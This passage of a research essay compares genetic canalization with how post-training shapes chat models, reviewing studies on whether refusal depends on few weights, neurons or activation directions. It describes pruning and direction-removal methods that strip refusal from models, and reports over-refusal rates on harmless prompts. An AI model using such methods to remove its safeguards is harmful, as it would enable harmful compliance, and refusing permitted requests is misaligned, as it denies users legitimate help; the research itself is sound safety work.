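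Later simulations in *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks* (Rünneburger and Le Rouzic, 2016) complicate the result. Gene activity could take any value from 0 to 1, and selection favoured a value of 0.5 in two of the six genes. After 10,000 generations, a typical mutation still shifted those two genes by about 0.08, compared with 0.004 for the genes without a target. But when the targets were fully off and fully on, the selected genes became strongly canalized. By analogy, a flat refusal might be easier to make robust than a graded judgement about borderline requests, though a six-gene simulation is weak evidence for that.

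### Canalization with few parts or many

A canalized trait need not have distributed robustness. Rünneburger and Le Rouzic found two mechanisms of canalization in their networks. Some genes had overlapping regulators, so losing one regulator hardly mattered. In other cases, unneeded genes were effectively disconnected from the network, which left fewer places where a mutation could do harm. The second mechanism concentrates a function in fewer genes while making it more robust to random mutations.

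*Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2026) compares two rules for a gene with five inputs. The first rule turns the gene on whenever the first input is on, or when an odd number of the other four are. The second turns it on whenever at least two of the five are on. If all five inputs start on, the gene stays on under the first rule after losing any or all of the other four inputs, but turns off after losing the first input alone. Under the second rule, it stays on after losing any three. Kadelka's measure of how often a few inputs settle the result is higher for the second rule, 0.426 against 0.336, although no single input can settle the result under that rule. Showing that a model tolerates many changes would therefore not reveal whether its refusals depend on one dominant part.

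Biological buffering does not depend on one special protein. *Channelling Evolution* describes a simulation, again with ten genes, in which knocking out a single gene released variation that the intact network had hidden. Pruning is the corresponding experiment on a language model.

### Does buffering help or hinder adaptation?

*Gene networks accelerate evolution by fitness landscape learning* (Reinitz, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2016) presents Waddington's view of adaptation as the exact opposite of Rutherford and Lindquist's. Waddington held that adaptation needs buffering because a useful new trait has to become stable, while Rutherford and Lindquist held that it needs buffering to fail because selection cannot act on genetic differences that do not affect an organism's traits.

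The two positions are compatible if they describe different times. While buffering works, new forms rarely appear and adaptation is slow, but genetic differences accumulate. When it fails, selection suddenly has many differences to act on, and a successful new form may later become canalized in turn. It is harder to say whether the released variation is useful. Many biologists regarded the deformities in Hsp90 experiments as harmful under any conditions. A 2025 experiment on flour beetles, *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, provides a counterexample. Impairing the protein revealed an inherited reduction in eye size that improved fitness under continuous light. This is a single trait in an artificial environment, so it shows only that released variation can be useful.

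Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015) approached the dispute through machine learning in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*. A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of the regularities they share with new cases. Kouvaris and colleagues argue that a population canalized to its past environments has overfitted to them in the same way.

In a simulation, gene networks evolved toward three target patterns in rotation, drawn from a family of 16 insect-like forms. Each form combined the same features differently, such as having or lacking front wings. At first the networks became better at producing both the three targets and the rest of the family. Later they kept improving on the three targets but got worse on the family as a whole. Random noise in the targets delayed this decline, and a penalty on strong connections prevented it. A penalty on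 the number of connections worked best, allowing the networks to produce all 16 forms. Too large a penalty, however, stopped them from learning anything.

Whether canalization hinders adaptation thus depends on what is canalized. A network that reliably produces three memorized forms can produce only those forms, but one that reliably produces working wings can combine those wings in new ways. Likewise, a chat model could reliably refuse either the phrasings in its training data or any request with a harmful purpose, however the user words it.

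### Two landscapes in one network

Kouvaris and colleagues tested networks on new targets, whereas quantization damages the network itself. *Deep CANALs* (Juliani, Safron and Kanai, 2024) separates these problems. It uses ideas from deep learning to refine CANAL, a theory that attributes many psychiatric conditions to overly entrenched patterns of thought and behaviour. The paper distinguishes two landscapes in a neural network. In one, the marble is the network's current activity, which moves as the network processes an input. In the other, the marble is the set of weights, which moves as the network learns. Either landscape can have too much canalization or too little, so more canalization is not always worse.

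*Deep CANALs* distinguishes canalization in the activity landscape from canalization in the weight landscape. This distinction is useful for chat models, although the paper is a theoretical one about brains and therapy and does not measure how chat models respond to damage. Refusal is canalized in the activity landscape if many wordings of a harmful request lead to the same refusal. It is canalized in the weight landscape if the model lies in a wide basin, a region of possible weights within which its measured performance hardly changes. A model could have one kind of canalization without the other. For example, it might refuse every rephrasing of a request but start to comply after its weights are rounded.

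### What the two theories predict

Pretraining text includes threats, scams and instructions for crimes, and a base model can continue all of them. Post-training may make such continuations improbable without removing the ability to write them. If post-training canalizes refusal in the weight landscape, the model should tolerate small changes of almost any kind, including kinds that never occurred in training. As the changes get larger, refusal should at some point fail abruptly, and the model should then give fluent replies that draw on what it learned in pretraining. HOT, by contrast, predicts that even a small change can do serious damage if it is of a kind that training did not prepare the model for.

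| Observation | Canalization predicts | HOT predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Small change of an unplanned kind | Refusal hardly moves | Refusal may already drop |
| The same change, gradually enlarged | A long flat stretch, then a steep drop | A drop that begins early |
| Changes of equal size but different pattern | Similar results while the changes are small | Very different results |
| More post-training | Refusal survives larger changes | Refusal fails after smaller unplanned changes |
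| Replies after refusal fails | Fluent behaviour from pretraining | Nothing specific |

Researchers could test the second row by scaling the rounding error E in Kaya's quantized copy, W + E. They would build models W + tE, with t rising from 0 (the original) through 1 (the quantized copy) to 2 or 3. If refusal held until t = 1.5 and then collapsed, that would favour canalization. A steady decline from t = 0.1 would favour HOT, particularly if shuffled errors of the same size did much less harm.

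Counting refusals is too crude for this test. Any single reply either refuses or complies, so the outcome must switch abruptly even if the model's underlying tendency changes smoothly. Across 100 requests, the total can decline smoothly even if each request has a sharp threshold, provided the thresholds fall at different values of t. Tracking the probability of refusal separately for each request would be better.

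An abrupt switch would also be weak evidence on its own, because many systems have thresholds that neither evolution nor training produced to protect them. The fourth row offers a better test. If post-training creates a wide basin, the basin should widen as post-training continues, which is the opposite of HOT's prediction.

Both theories could also be partly right. A valley may have high walls on most sides and a low pass on one. Random changes would seldom push the model out of such a valley, but a change toward the pass would do so easily. The model could therefore look canalized if tested only with random noise, and like a HOT system if tested only with worst-case changes.

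### No population, no generations

Mitteroecker and Stansfield distinguish two meanings of canalization: a mechanism that corrects deviations in one developing individual, and a pattern across a population in which genetic differences have little effect. Only the first applies to a single language model. Hidden variation in flies consists of differences between individuals, which accumulate because selection cannot act on them. A chat model's suppressed behaviours are all in one set of weights, and they are there because pretraining directly rewarded predicting text that contained them. The closest match to the flies' hidden variation would be differences between several models trained with the same recipe but different random starting weights. If these models refused requests equally often when intact but behaved very differently after the same damage, they would resemble the fly strains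 with impaired Hsp90.

The lack of generations is a bigger problem for the prediction of wide tolerance. In Siegal and Bergman's simulation, mutations kept altering the networks, and those that no longer settled into a stable state were removed. Ordinary post-training has no such filter because it never scores damaged copies of the model. A language model also cannot fail to settle, since it passes each token through a fixed number of layers and always produces an output. If chat models do tolerate small changes to their weights, the tolerance must come from something else, such as spare capacity or the noise that small batches of examples add to training.

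## How post-training changes weights and representations

The first of the four claims is that post-training concentrates computation in a few parts of the network. If this happened across the whole model, it should leave traces in the weights or activations. Developers have published both the base and post-trained versions of many open models, so researchers can compare them weight by weight.

### Singular values and effective rank

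A weight matrix is a table of weights that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first number by 3 and leaves the second unchanged stretches inputs by a factor of 3 along one direction and 1 along the other. These factors are its singular values. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, stretches each by a singular value, and turns it into an output direction. In symbols, W = UΣVᵀ, where V holds the input directions, Σ the singular values and U the output directions.

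The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero, here 2. A matrix with singular values 3 and 0.001 also has rank 2, although its second direction contributes almost nothing. Effective rank takes the sizes into account. If pᵢ is each singular value's share of their total, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The shares 0.75 and 0.25 give an effective rank of 1.75. Equal shares would give 2, and the effective rank falls toward 1 as one direction dominates. If training changed the singular values from 3 and 1 to 3.4 and 0.2, the effective rank would drop to 1.24 because the matrix would be more concentrated in one direction.

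### Almost every tensor changes, but only slightly

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight base models from four families with their chat versions. Post-training changed nearly all of the tensors, the arrays that store a model's weights. Only 2 of 339 tensors, both small, stayed identical in Qwen2.5-7B, and none of 291 did in Llama-3.1-8B.

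The changes were small, though. Wang grouped the tensors into blocks, each containing one layer's attention heads and neurons, and measured cosine similarity. This is 1 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, and it was at least 0.99 in every block of every model. The size of the difference, as a share of the size of the original weights, averaged between 0.6% in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 15.6% in Llama-3.2-1B, and was below 5% in six of the eight models. Long further training on code or mathematics changes the weights much more. Qwen2.5 models trained this way had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.75 with their general base models.

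If the weights follow a bell curve, 4-bit rounding in groups of 64 changes them by about 9%, so it would move the weights of those six models further than post-training did. Rounding would not necessarily undo post-training, because post-training adjusts weights to change behaviour, while rounding errors are not selected for their effect on behaviour.

Changes of similar size can also have very different effects. Wang moved one block at a time from its chat version back toward its base version and measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. In four models, moving any one block raised the prediction error by at most 0.0062 nats, which makes the correct next token about 0.6% less probable. In Llama-3.2-1B, post-training had changed every block by 12% to 17%. Moving most of these blocks also made almost no difference, but moving the last one raised the error by up to 2.76 nats, which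 makes the correct token about 16 times less probable.

### Scaling and rotation

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found that post-training multiplied nearly all singular values by the same factor. The factor was 0.90 to 0.91 for every type of matrix in the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about 0.996 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.999 in Qwen2.5-14B. Small changes could still concentrate a matrix if they strengthened its leading directions at the expense of the others, but uniform scaling leaves every direction's share unchanged. For example, scaling singular values of 3 and 1 by 0.9 gives 2.7 and 0.9, and the effective rank stays at 1.75.

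Models that had learned from long worked solutions were a partial exception. Their attention output matrices, which combine the results of the attention heads, grew by 36% to 41%, while the other matrices changed by less than 5%. This growth may have given attention more influence, but it was again nearly uniform within each matrix, so it did not narrow the matrices.

He and Cao tested whether the exact singular values mattered by replacing those in the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the base model's, all multiplied by one factor. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, went from 85.1% to 85.6%. When they used singular values from a model with different pretraining, accuracy was 0%.

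Post-training also applied nearly the same rotation to the input and output directions of each matrix. A rotation changes which inputs a matrix responds to most strongly, but not its effective rank. He and Cao think the matching rotations preserve what the model learned in pretraining. A simpler possible explanation is that when neighbouring singular values are close together, almost any small change to a matrix rotates its input and output directions about equally. Their comparison model had different pretraining and was much further from the base model than the chat version was, so a random change of the same size as post-training would be a better control.

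Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that supervised fine-tuning clearly shifted the singular values and rotated the leading directions, while reinforcement learning left both nearly intact. He and Cao, by contrast, report the same pattern of scaling and rotation for both methods. The disagreement may come partly from how Zhu and colleagues measured drift. They counted any change in singular values, so shrinking all of them by 10% would register as a drift of 0.10 even though it would not concentrate them in fewer directions.

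### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Reinforcement learning seems to fit the claim better. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference optimization. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. They then repeated the training for one reinforcement learning method and one preference optimization method, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models were at least as accurate as those from the first run, and every weight matched to within 0.0001.

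Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread about evenly over the layers and over nearly all the matrices, rather than forming a compact module. The matrices of changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most changes fall in the middle layers instead, and that the share of changed weights grows as training continues.

Later work attributes much of this sparsity to rounding. Models usually run in a 16-bit format that cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008 to register, but a typical step of reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that each training step produced updates for about 99% of the weights,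 yet about 99% of the 16-bit values stayed the same from one step to the next. The training software also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where the small changes add up until some are large enough to alter the 16-bit values.

Zhu and colleagues counted the changed weights again, using a test suited to 16-bit numbers. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The methods still differed, but most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. They also cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the sparsity mostly disappears if the weights are in 32-bit format.

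Rounding hides small changes, but it doesn't fully explain which weights visibly change. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that other developers had trained from the same starting point with different data and methods. In one layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. In another model, they rearranged the internals of two layers without altering what the layers computed, and the overlap in those layers fell to the level expected by chance. The structure left by pretraining therefore helps determine which weights change.

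Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how much a small change in each weight affects the outputs of the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They then used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train only the 0.1% of weights with the largest effect. This produced 85% of the improvement from training all the weights, far more than training random subsets of the same size. These weights were already unusually influential in the base model, so finding a few influential weights in a chat model does not show that post-training concentrated influence in them.

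### Why changed weights don't locate a behaviour

A behaviour may depend on many weights that post-training never changed. Suppose a thousand neurons each make a refusal slightly more probable, but one weight elsewhere suppresses refusals. If post-training set only that weight to zero, the resulting refusals would still depend on all thousand neurons.

Conversely, post-training could adjust every weight slightly, yet route all warning signs in a request through one neuron that alone triggers refusal. Removing that neuron would end all refusals.

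Mukherjee and colleagues note that a sparse change to the weights does not make the model itself sparse. Weights can also change greatly without affecting function. In Wang's experiments, reordering the neurons in one block, along with their connections, left the block's output the same but cut the cosine similarity of the affected weights from about 1 to 0.002. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the shift in a model's outputs on the new task was a good predictor of how much it forgot during further training, while neither the size nor the sparsity of the weight change predicted this consistently.

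### Representations expand, then contract

Activations are closer than weights to what a network computes. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied public versions of Tülu-3.1-8B, an open chat model, from each stage of post-training. They gave these versions 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the last layer's activations at the final token of each passage. They then calculated the activations' effective rank, using pᵢ in the formula for the share of variance along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank would be 1 if the activations varied along only one direction, and 1,000 if they varied equally along a thousand.

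The effective rank of the activations rose throughout supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, meaning that they spread over more directions. It then fell throughout reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule scores the model's outputs.

The contraction coincided with less varied problem-solving. On competition maths problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning solved more problems than its predecessor when both models had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when both had 256. Reinforcement learning had apparently made the model produce its usual solutions more reliably and unusual ones less often.

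A lower effective rank doesn't necessarily mean that the model depends on fewer directions, because directions that contribute little to the effective rank can still be essential. Li and colleagues took two pretrained models and kept only the ten directions with the most variance. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5% in one model and from 97.0% to 15.5% in the other. Removing the highest-variance directions instead made little difference.

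Wider representations did not come with greater robustness to unfamiliar data either. Li and colleagues applied the same supervised fine-tuning to versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, with different amounts of pretraining. Versions with more pretraining had a higher effective rank, meaning their representations were spread over more directions. They fitted new examples from the fine-tuning dataset better but did worse on a related dataset. Because effective rank changed along with the amount of pretraining, the experiment can't separate their effects.

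### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence

A measurement of the whole model can miss a change in one behaviour. Du and colleagues examined four functions separately, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

To find where the base and chat models store facts, researchers ran each model on a true and a false statement that differed only in their subject, such as the name of a city. They copied activations from the true statement's run into the false statement's run, one layer and token at a time, and recorded where this pushed the answer toward "true". The maps for the two models were almost identical, with correlations of 0.98 or more. Copying activations from the base model into the chat model nearly always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. Post-training had evidently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

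Du and colleagues found a direction for truthfulness in activation space by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. A classifier can use this direction to tell true statements from false ones. On the chat model's activations, a classifier built from the base model worked about as well as one built from the chat model itself, and the two differed by less than four percentage points on six datasets.

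Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in the base and chat models in the same way, using harmful and harmless requests, and the two directions had little in common. Removing the chat model's direction from its activations cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction instead left them at 95%.

A direction is a pattern across thousands of activations, and many attention heads and neurons may contribute to it, so the fall to 1% doesn't prove that refusal is concentrated. Deleting heads and neurons shows more directly how many of them refusal needs. The effect of removing the direction also varied between models. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B that another developer had post-trained with only supervised fine-tuning, removing the model's own refusal direction cut refusals only from 99% to 79%. The later stages of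 post-training might explain why the chat model depended more on one direction, but the two models also learned from different data.

Post-trained models differ from base models in how confident they are about the next token, and Du and colleagues could not explain why. Certain neurons raise or lower confidence without changing which token the model ranks first. Du and colleagues found largely the same neurons doing this in both versions, with similar strength, so these neurons don't account for the difference.

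### Which methods concentrate the whole model

Supervised fine-tuning shows no sign of narrowing the set of directions a model uses. It changes most of the weights, and in Tülu it spread activations over more directions. Zhu and colleagues report that it disturbs the singular values, but this is evidence of a larger change to the matrices, not of a narrower set of directions.

In Tülu's 8-billion-weight model, preference optimization left 81% of the weights unchanged, but the effective rank of the activations rose, meaning that they spread across more dimensions. The activations are the better guide to whether the model became more concentrated, because rounding can hide many small weight changes and the number of unchanged weights doesn't show which parts the model uses. On that evidence, preference optimization did not concentrate the model either.

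Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards is the only method with some evidence of concentration, namely a lower effective rank and less varied solutions. This evidence is correlational and comes from one series of models. It may not apply to reinforcement learning that rewards refusals, because it comes from training on tasks with checkable answers. Refusal is a small part of what a chat model does, so after any of the three methods it could depend on a few neurons or attention heads without noticeably changing the effective rank on ordinary web text.

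## Deleting parts of the network: how localized safety behaviour is

The most direct way to find out how many parts of a chat model are needed for refusal is to delete some of them and see whether the model still refuses. Experiments in 2024 seemed to show that refusal is highly concentrated in a few parts. Later results are more mixed, and some of the most extreme concentration existed before post-training began.

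### What a deletion can and cannot show

If a model stops refusing after researchers delete one part of it but keeps its other abilities, refusal needed that part. The part need not contain the whole refusal mechanism, though, because other parts may produce the refusal and depend on the deleted part to work.

If the model still refuses after a part is deleted, that part may have been irrelevant, or other parts may have compensated for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) deleted one attention layer and found that another layer compensated. Suppose an attention head adds 4 points to a model's score for refusing, and the other heads add 3 extra points when it is deleted. Deleting the head lowers the score by only 1 point, so the experiment underestimates its normal contribution by three quarters. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair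 for many attention heads in the later layers of several models, although the repair was incomplete.

Self-repair appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so rewards a network for coping with their loss. Networks can therefore become somewhat tolerant of damage without being rewarded for it in training, as Siegal and Bergman's simulated gene networks did. But the self-repair experiments tested how models predict ordinary text and recall facts, so they do not show that refusal recovers in the same way.

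Deletion can also exaggerate the loss of safety behaviour. A badly damaged model writes nonsense, which contains no refusal phrase, so researchers who only count refusal phrases will mistake it for compliance. They therefore need to check that the damaged model can still do other things.

### Three percent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter to refusal but not to general ability. In Meta's Llama2-chat models, removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the compliance rate from 0 to over 90%. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in the weight matrices, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect. In one case the compliance rate reached 71% while average accuracy on six standard tasks stayed at 0.58, the same as the intact model's.

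Wei and colleagues suggested that this sparsity may explain why safety training is so easy to undo. But 3% of a model with seven billion weights is about 200 million weights, which is far from a single point of failure. They counted a model as usable if its accuracy stayed above 0.50. Random guessing on the six tasks would average about 0.375, so a model at 0.50 has lost roughly two fifths of its above-chance accuracy.

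The search also deliberately excluded any weight important to general ability. When Wei and colleagues instead removed the weights that mattered most to refusal, regardless of what else those weights did, accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. So refusal relies heavily on parts that the model also uses for other tasks. The 3% is only the portion that can be separated from general ability, so it is a poor guide to how many parts contribute to refusal in total.

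### One direction, then several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the activations of each chat model they tested that was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. Du and colleagues later found that removing such a direction nearly ended one model's refusals but not another's, which suggests that the result depends on how developers trained the model.

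*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two results from 2025 that suggest a more complicated geometry. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse, so it may still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed the refusal.

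Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction in the activations, but adding any of these directions had much the same effect, and several refusal components remained after deletion. They explain these results by a core of features that all the kinds share, plus others specific to each kind.

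A shared core would be vulnerable to an attacker who knows where it is, but accidental damage to a few of its attention heads and neurons might only weaken it.

### Which layers carry refusal

Researchers can also transplant parts instead of deleting them. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart without that training, using two such pairs of models. Transplanting a part tests whether it is enough to produce refusal, while deleting it tests whether refusal needs it.

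The largest test used 100 harmful requests that one safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. Copying all the feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons, from the first model into the second restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention layers restored 8. The remaining refusals evidently depended on both sets of layers or on something outside them.

This comparison does not control for the number of weights transplanted. The model's feed-forward layers contain about seven times as many weights as its attention layers, which is close to the ratio of refusals the two transplants restored. That is what one would expect if a weight mattered about equally in either kind of layer. The feed-forward transplant also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 for the attention transplant.

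Zong and colleagues then divided the feed-forward layers into blocks of four and added the most helpful block at each step. They ran this search on three sets of 30 or fewer harmful requests for each pair of models, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because in one search no single block restored any refusals, and in another, five blocks tied, so a secondary criterion (the number of other harmless replies) decided the order.

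In the test with 100 requests, layers 8 to 11 were again the best single block, but they restored only 13 refusals. The next best restored 11. It took four of the seven blocks to restore more than half:

| Feed-forward blocks copied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals restored, of 100 | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 |

The last block reduced refusals slightly, so the blocks interact. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is localized, but their numbers better fit the weaker description that some layers matter more than others and no small group is enough. The two pairs also differed in where refusal lay. In one pair, copying the second half of the network restored more refusals than copying the first half (44 against 24 of 100). In the other pair, tested on 30 requests, copying the first half restored 18 refusals and copying the second half restored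 none.

### The training method changes how refusal works

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem's comparison of three post-training methods is more informative about whether optimization causes concentration. Nguyen and colleagues measured behaviour and also copied activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to estimate how much individual attention heads and feed-forward layers promoted or suppressed refusal. The compliance rates below come from 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised. The last column comes from 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

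| Model | Training method | Strongest influences on refusal | Compliance rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain fine-tuning | One late attention head, which suppresses refusal | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning with reasoning | The last feed-forward layer | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference optimization | Spread over feed-forward layers | 1.2% | 34.4% |
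| Gemma-2-9B | Plain fine-tuning | Nearly even | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Two late feed-forward layers with opposite effects | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Preference optimization | Nearly even | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain fine-tuning | Late feed-forward layers | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning with reasoning | One late feed-forward layer, which suppresses refusal | 4.3% | 24.0% |
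| Qwen3-8B | Preference optimization | Late feed-forward layers | 3.8% | 32.0% |

In both Llama and Gemma, preference optimization produced the lowest compliance rates and spread the influence on refusal over several parts of the network. This is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if stronger optimization toward refusal concentrated it, since the models that refuse most reliably would then depend on the fewest parts.

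This is still weak evidence for distributed robustness. Nguyen and colleagues examined only the most influential layers and heads in detail, so an even spread among those is little guide to the rest of the network. Different measures of concentration can also give different results. In Llama trained on reasoning, the refusal direction grew gradually from layer to layer without a sharp peak, yet one feed-forward layer had by far the largest effect on refusal. Small differences in these measurements may also be noise, since 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model.

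The study proposes three criteria for safe alignment. Refusal should not depend too much on any one type of component, pushing a model toward safety should not reduce its general ability, and developers should be able to correct its safety behaviour through small, local edits. None of the training methods met all three. In Llama, for example, a moderate push along the refusal direction cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions to 0–4% under every training method. In Gemma, accuracy stayed stable, but the preference-optimized version refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts.

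The first and third criteria conflict almost by definition. If many parts of the network contribute to refusals, changing one should not change the behaviour much. When Nguyen and colleagues adjusted a single attention head in the plainly fine-tuned Gemma, compliance barely fell, which they attribute to the Hydra effect. If so, the failure of a local correction is a sign of the robustness that the first criterion requires. A developer may have to choose between these two criteria, but that is a different trade-off from the one between preferred behaviour and robustness.

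### Post-training concentrates the production of harmful answers

The best evidence that post-training concentrates a behaviour in a few weights concerns harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that chat models need to comply with harmful requests once an attack has bypassed refusal. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, sharply reduced harmful compliance and left most other abilities nearly intact. Removing random weights of similar magnitude did not have this effect, and neither did removing the weights ranked just below the selected ones.

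Weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered to others, such as hate speech. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks. The same method found no comparably separable set of weights for factual knowledge, so it does not isolate a few weights for every ability.

Orgad and colleagues compared base and chat models and also followed OLMo-3-7B through its published training stages. In the base models, reducing harmful answers usually reduced general ability too. As post-training went on, it became easier to reduce harmful answers without that loss, especially after preference optimization. This is one of the few measurements of concentration across successive training stages, and it supports the first of the four claims. But the later stages also involved more training of every kind, and only a controlled experiment could show that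 safety training was responsible. One model with instruction tuning but no explicit safety training did not show the effect once refusal was disabled, which suggests that instruction tuning alone is not enough.

This concentration does not necessarily make refusal fragile, because damaging these weights makes a model refuse more. The pruned models became overcautious and declined some harmless requests for financial advice. Post-training may have made one behaviour depend on a small set of weights, but developers are trying to suppress that behaviour.

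### Refusal circuits in base models

Refusal may also be concentrated in a few neurons before post-training. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three base models for a small group of neurons that could produce refusals on its own, and found one in each model containing less than 1% of the neurons. With all other neurons switched off, the models refused 100% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 16–48% for the intact base models. Deleting the group instead nearly eliminated refusal and raised the compliance rate on another set from 33–48% to 88–91%. Deleting the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

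The deletion result is stronger evidence than the 100% refusal rate on harmful requests, because a group of neurons that produced a refusal to every request would also reach 100%. The search also selected neurons for producing refusals, so it may have combined parts that do not normally work together into a refusing network.

Yu and colleagues repeated the search at one point during safety training and found different groups of neurons that could each produce refusals. Only 26% of the neurons in either group belonged to both. Yu and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. But two groups of 100 neurons with that overlap share about 41, so deleting one group also removes about two fifths of the other. That would explain how a model could contain several refusal circuits and still lose nearly all its refusals when one is deleted.

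They also confined safety training to one such group of neurons. On average, the resulting models complied with fewer harmful requests than conventionally trained ones, refused fewer harmless ones and kept more of their general ability. Concentrating the training thus seemed to help, but none of these measures covers tolerance of damage, so it could have a hidden cost there.

### Three neurons that every version needs

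The most extreme concentration involves general language ability and has little to do with safety. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose loss destroys the ability to write coherent text. The set contained 3 of 1.1 billion neurons in the chat version of Qwen2.5-72B, and 7 neurons in the chat version of Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy on seven benchmarks fell to zero.

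They then deleted the same neurons from related base models and measured perplexity on ordinary text:

| Model | Version | Neurons deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Base | 3 | 5.50 | 51,351 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Chat | 3 | 6.48 | 22,315 |
| Llama-3-70B | Base | 7 | 4.35 | 33,289,073 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Base | 7 | 4.25 | 21,410,523 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Chat | 7 | 5.54 | 3,850,230 |

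The base models collapsed at least as badly, so the dependence on these neurons must come from pretraining or the architecture. An experimenter who tested only the chat models might have blamed post-training.

Qin and colleagues also deleted every combination of the four critical neurons in a small Llama model. The intact model's perplexity was 17.9. It was at most 18.5 with any one of the four deleted, at most 24.9 with any three deleted, and about 1.6 million with all four deleted. As with the two roundworm genes, single deletions would not have shown how much damage deleting them together causes.

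Even so, these models tolerate random damage. If pruning removed 1% of neurons at random, the chance of losing all three critical neurons in Qwen2.5-72B would be one in a million. Their loss would also be obvious, because the model would write strings of backslashes and fail any test. A safety mechanism could be equally concentrated and fail much less visibly, but the critical neurons are not evidence that such a mechanism exists.

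### Six models and one sentence

Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, compared base and chat versions on an ability that both have, so the comparison has the baseline that is missing for refusal. Jeong gave six models the prompt "The capital of France is" and disturbed eight components in each. Jeong disturbed each component in three separate ways, by switching it off, doubling its strength and replacing its output with its average, which made 24 disturbances per model. A disturbance counted as a failure if it changed the most probable next word.

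| Model family | Failures, base | Failures, chat | Top word and its probability, base | Top word and its probability, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 8 | "a", 20.7% | "Paris", 20.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 2 | "Paris", 24.4% | "Paris", 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 3 | "Paris", 45.1% | "Paris", 51.1% |

Post-training seemed to make Gemma more fragile and Llama less so, while Qwen stayed the same. Jeong suggests that post-training strengthens or preserves the mechanism for recalling a fact if the base model already has one, and otherwise builds a new, fragile one.

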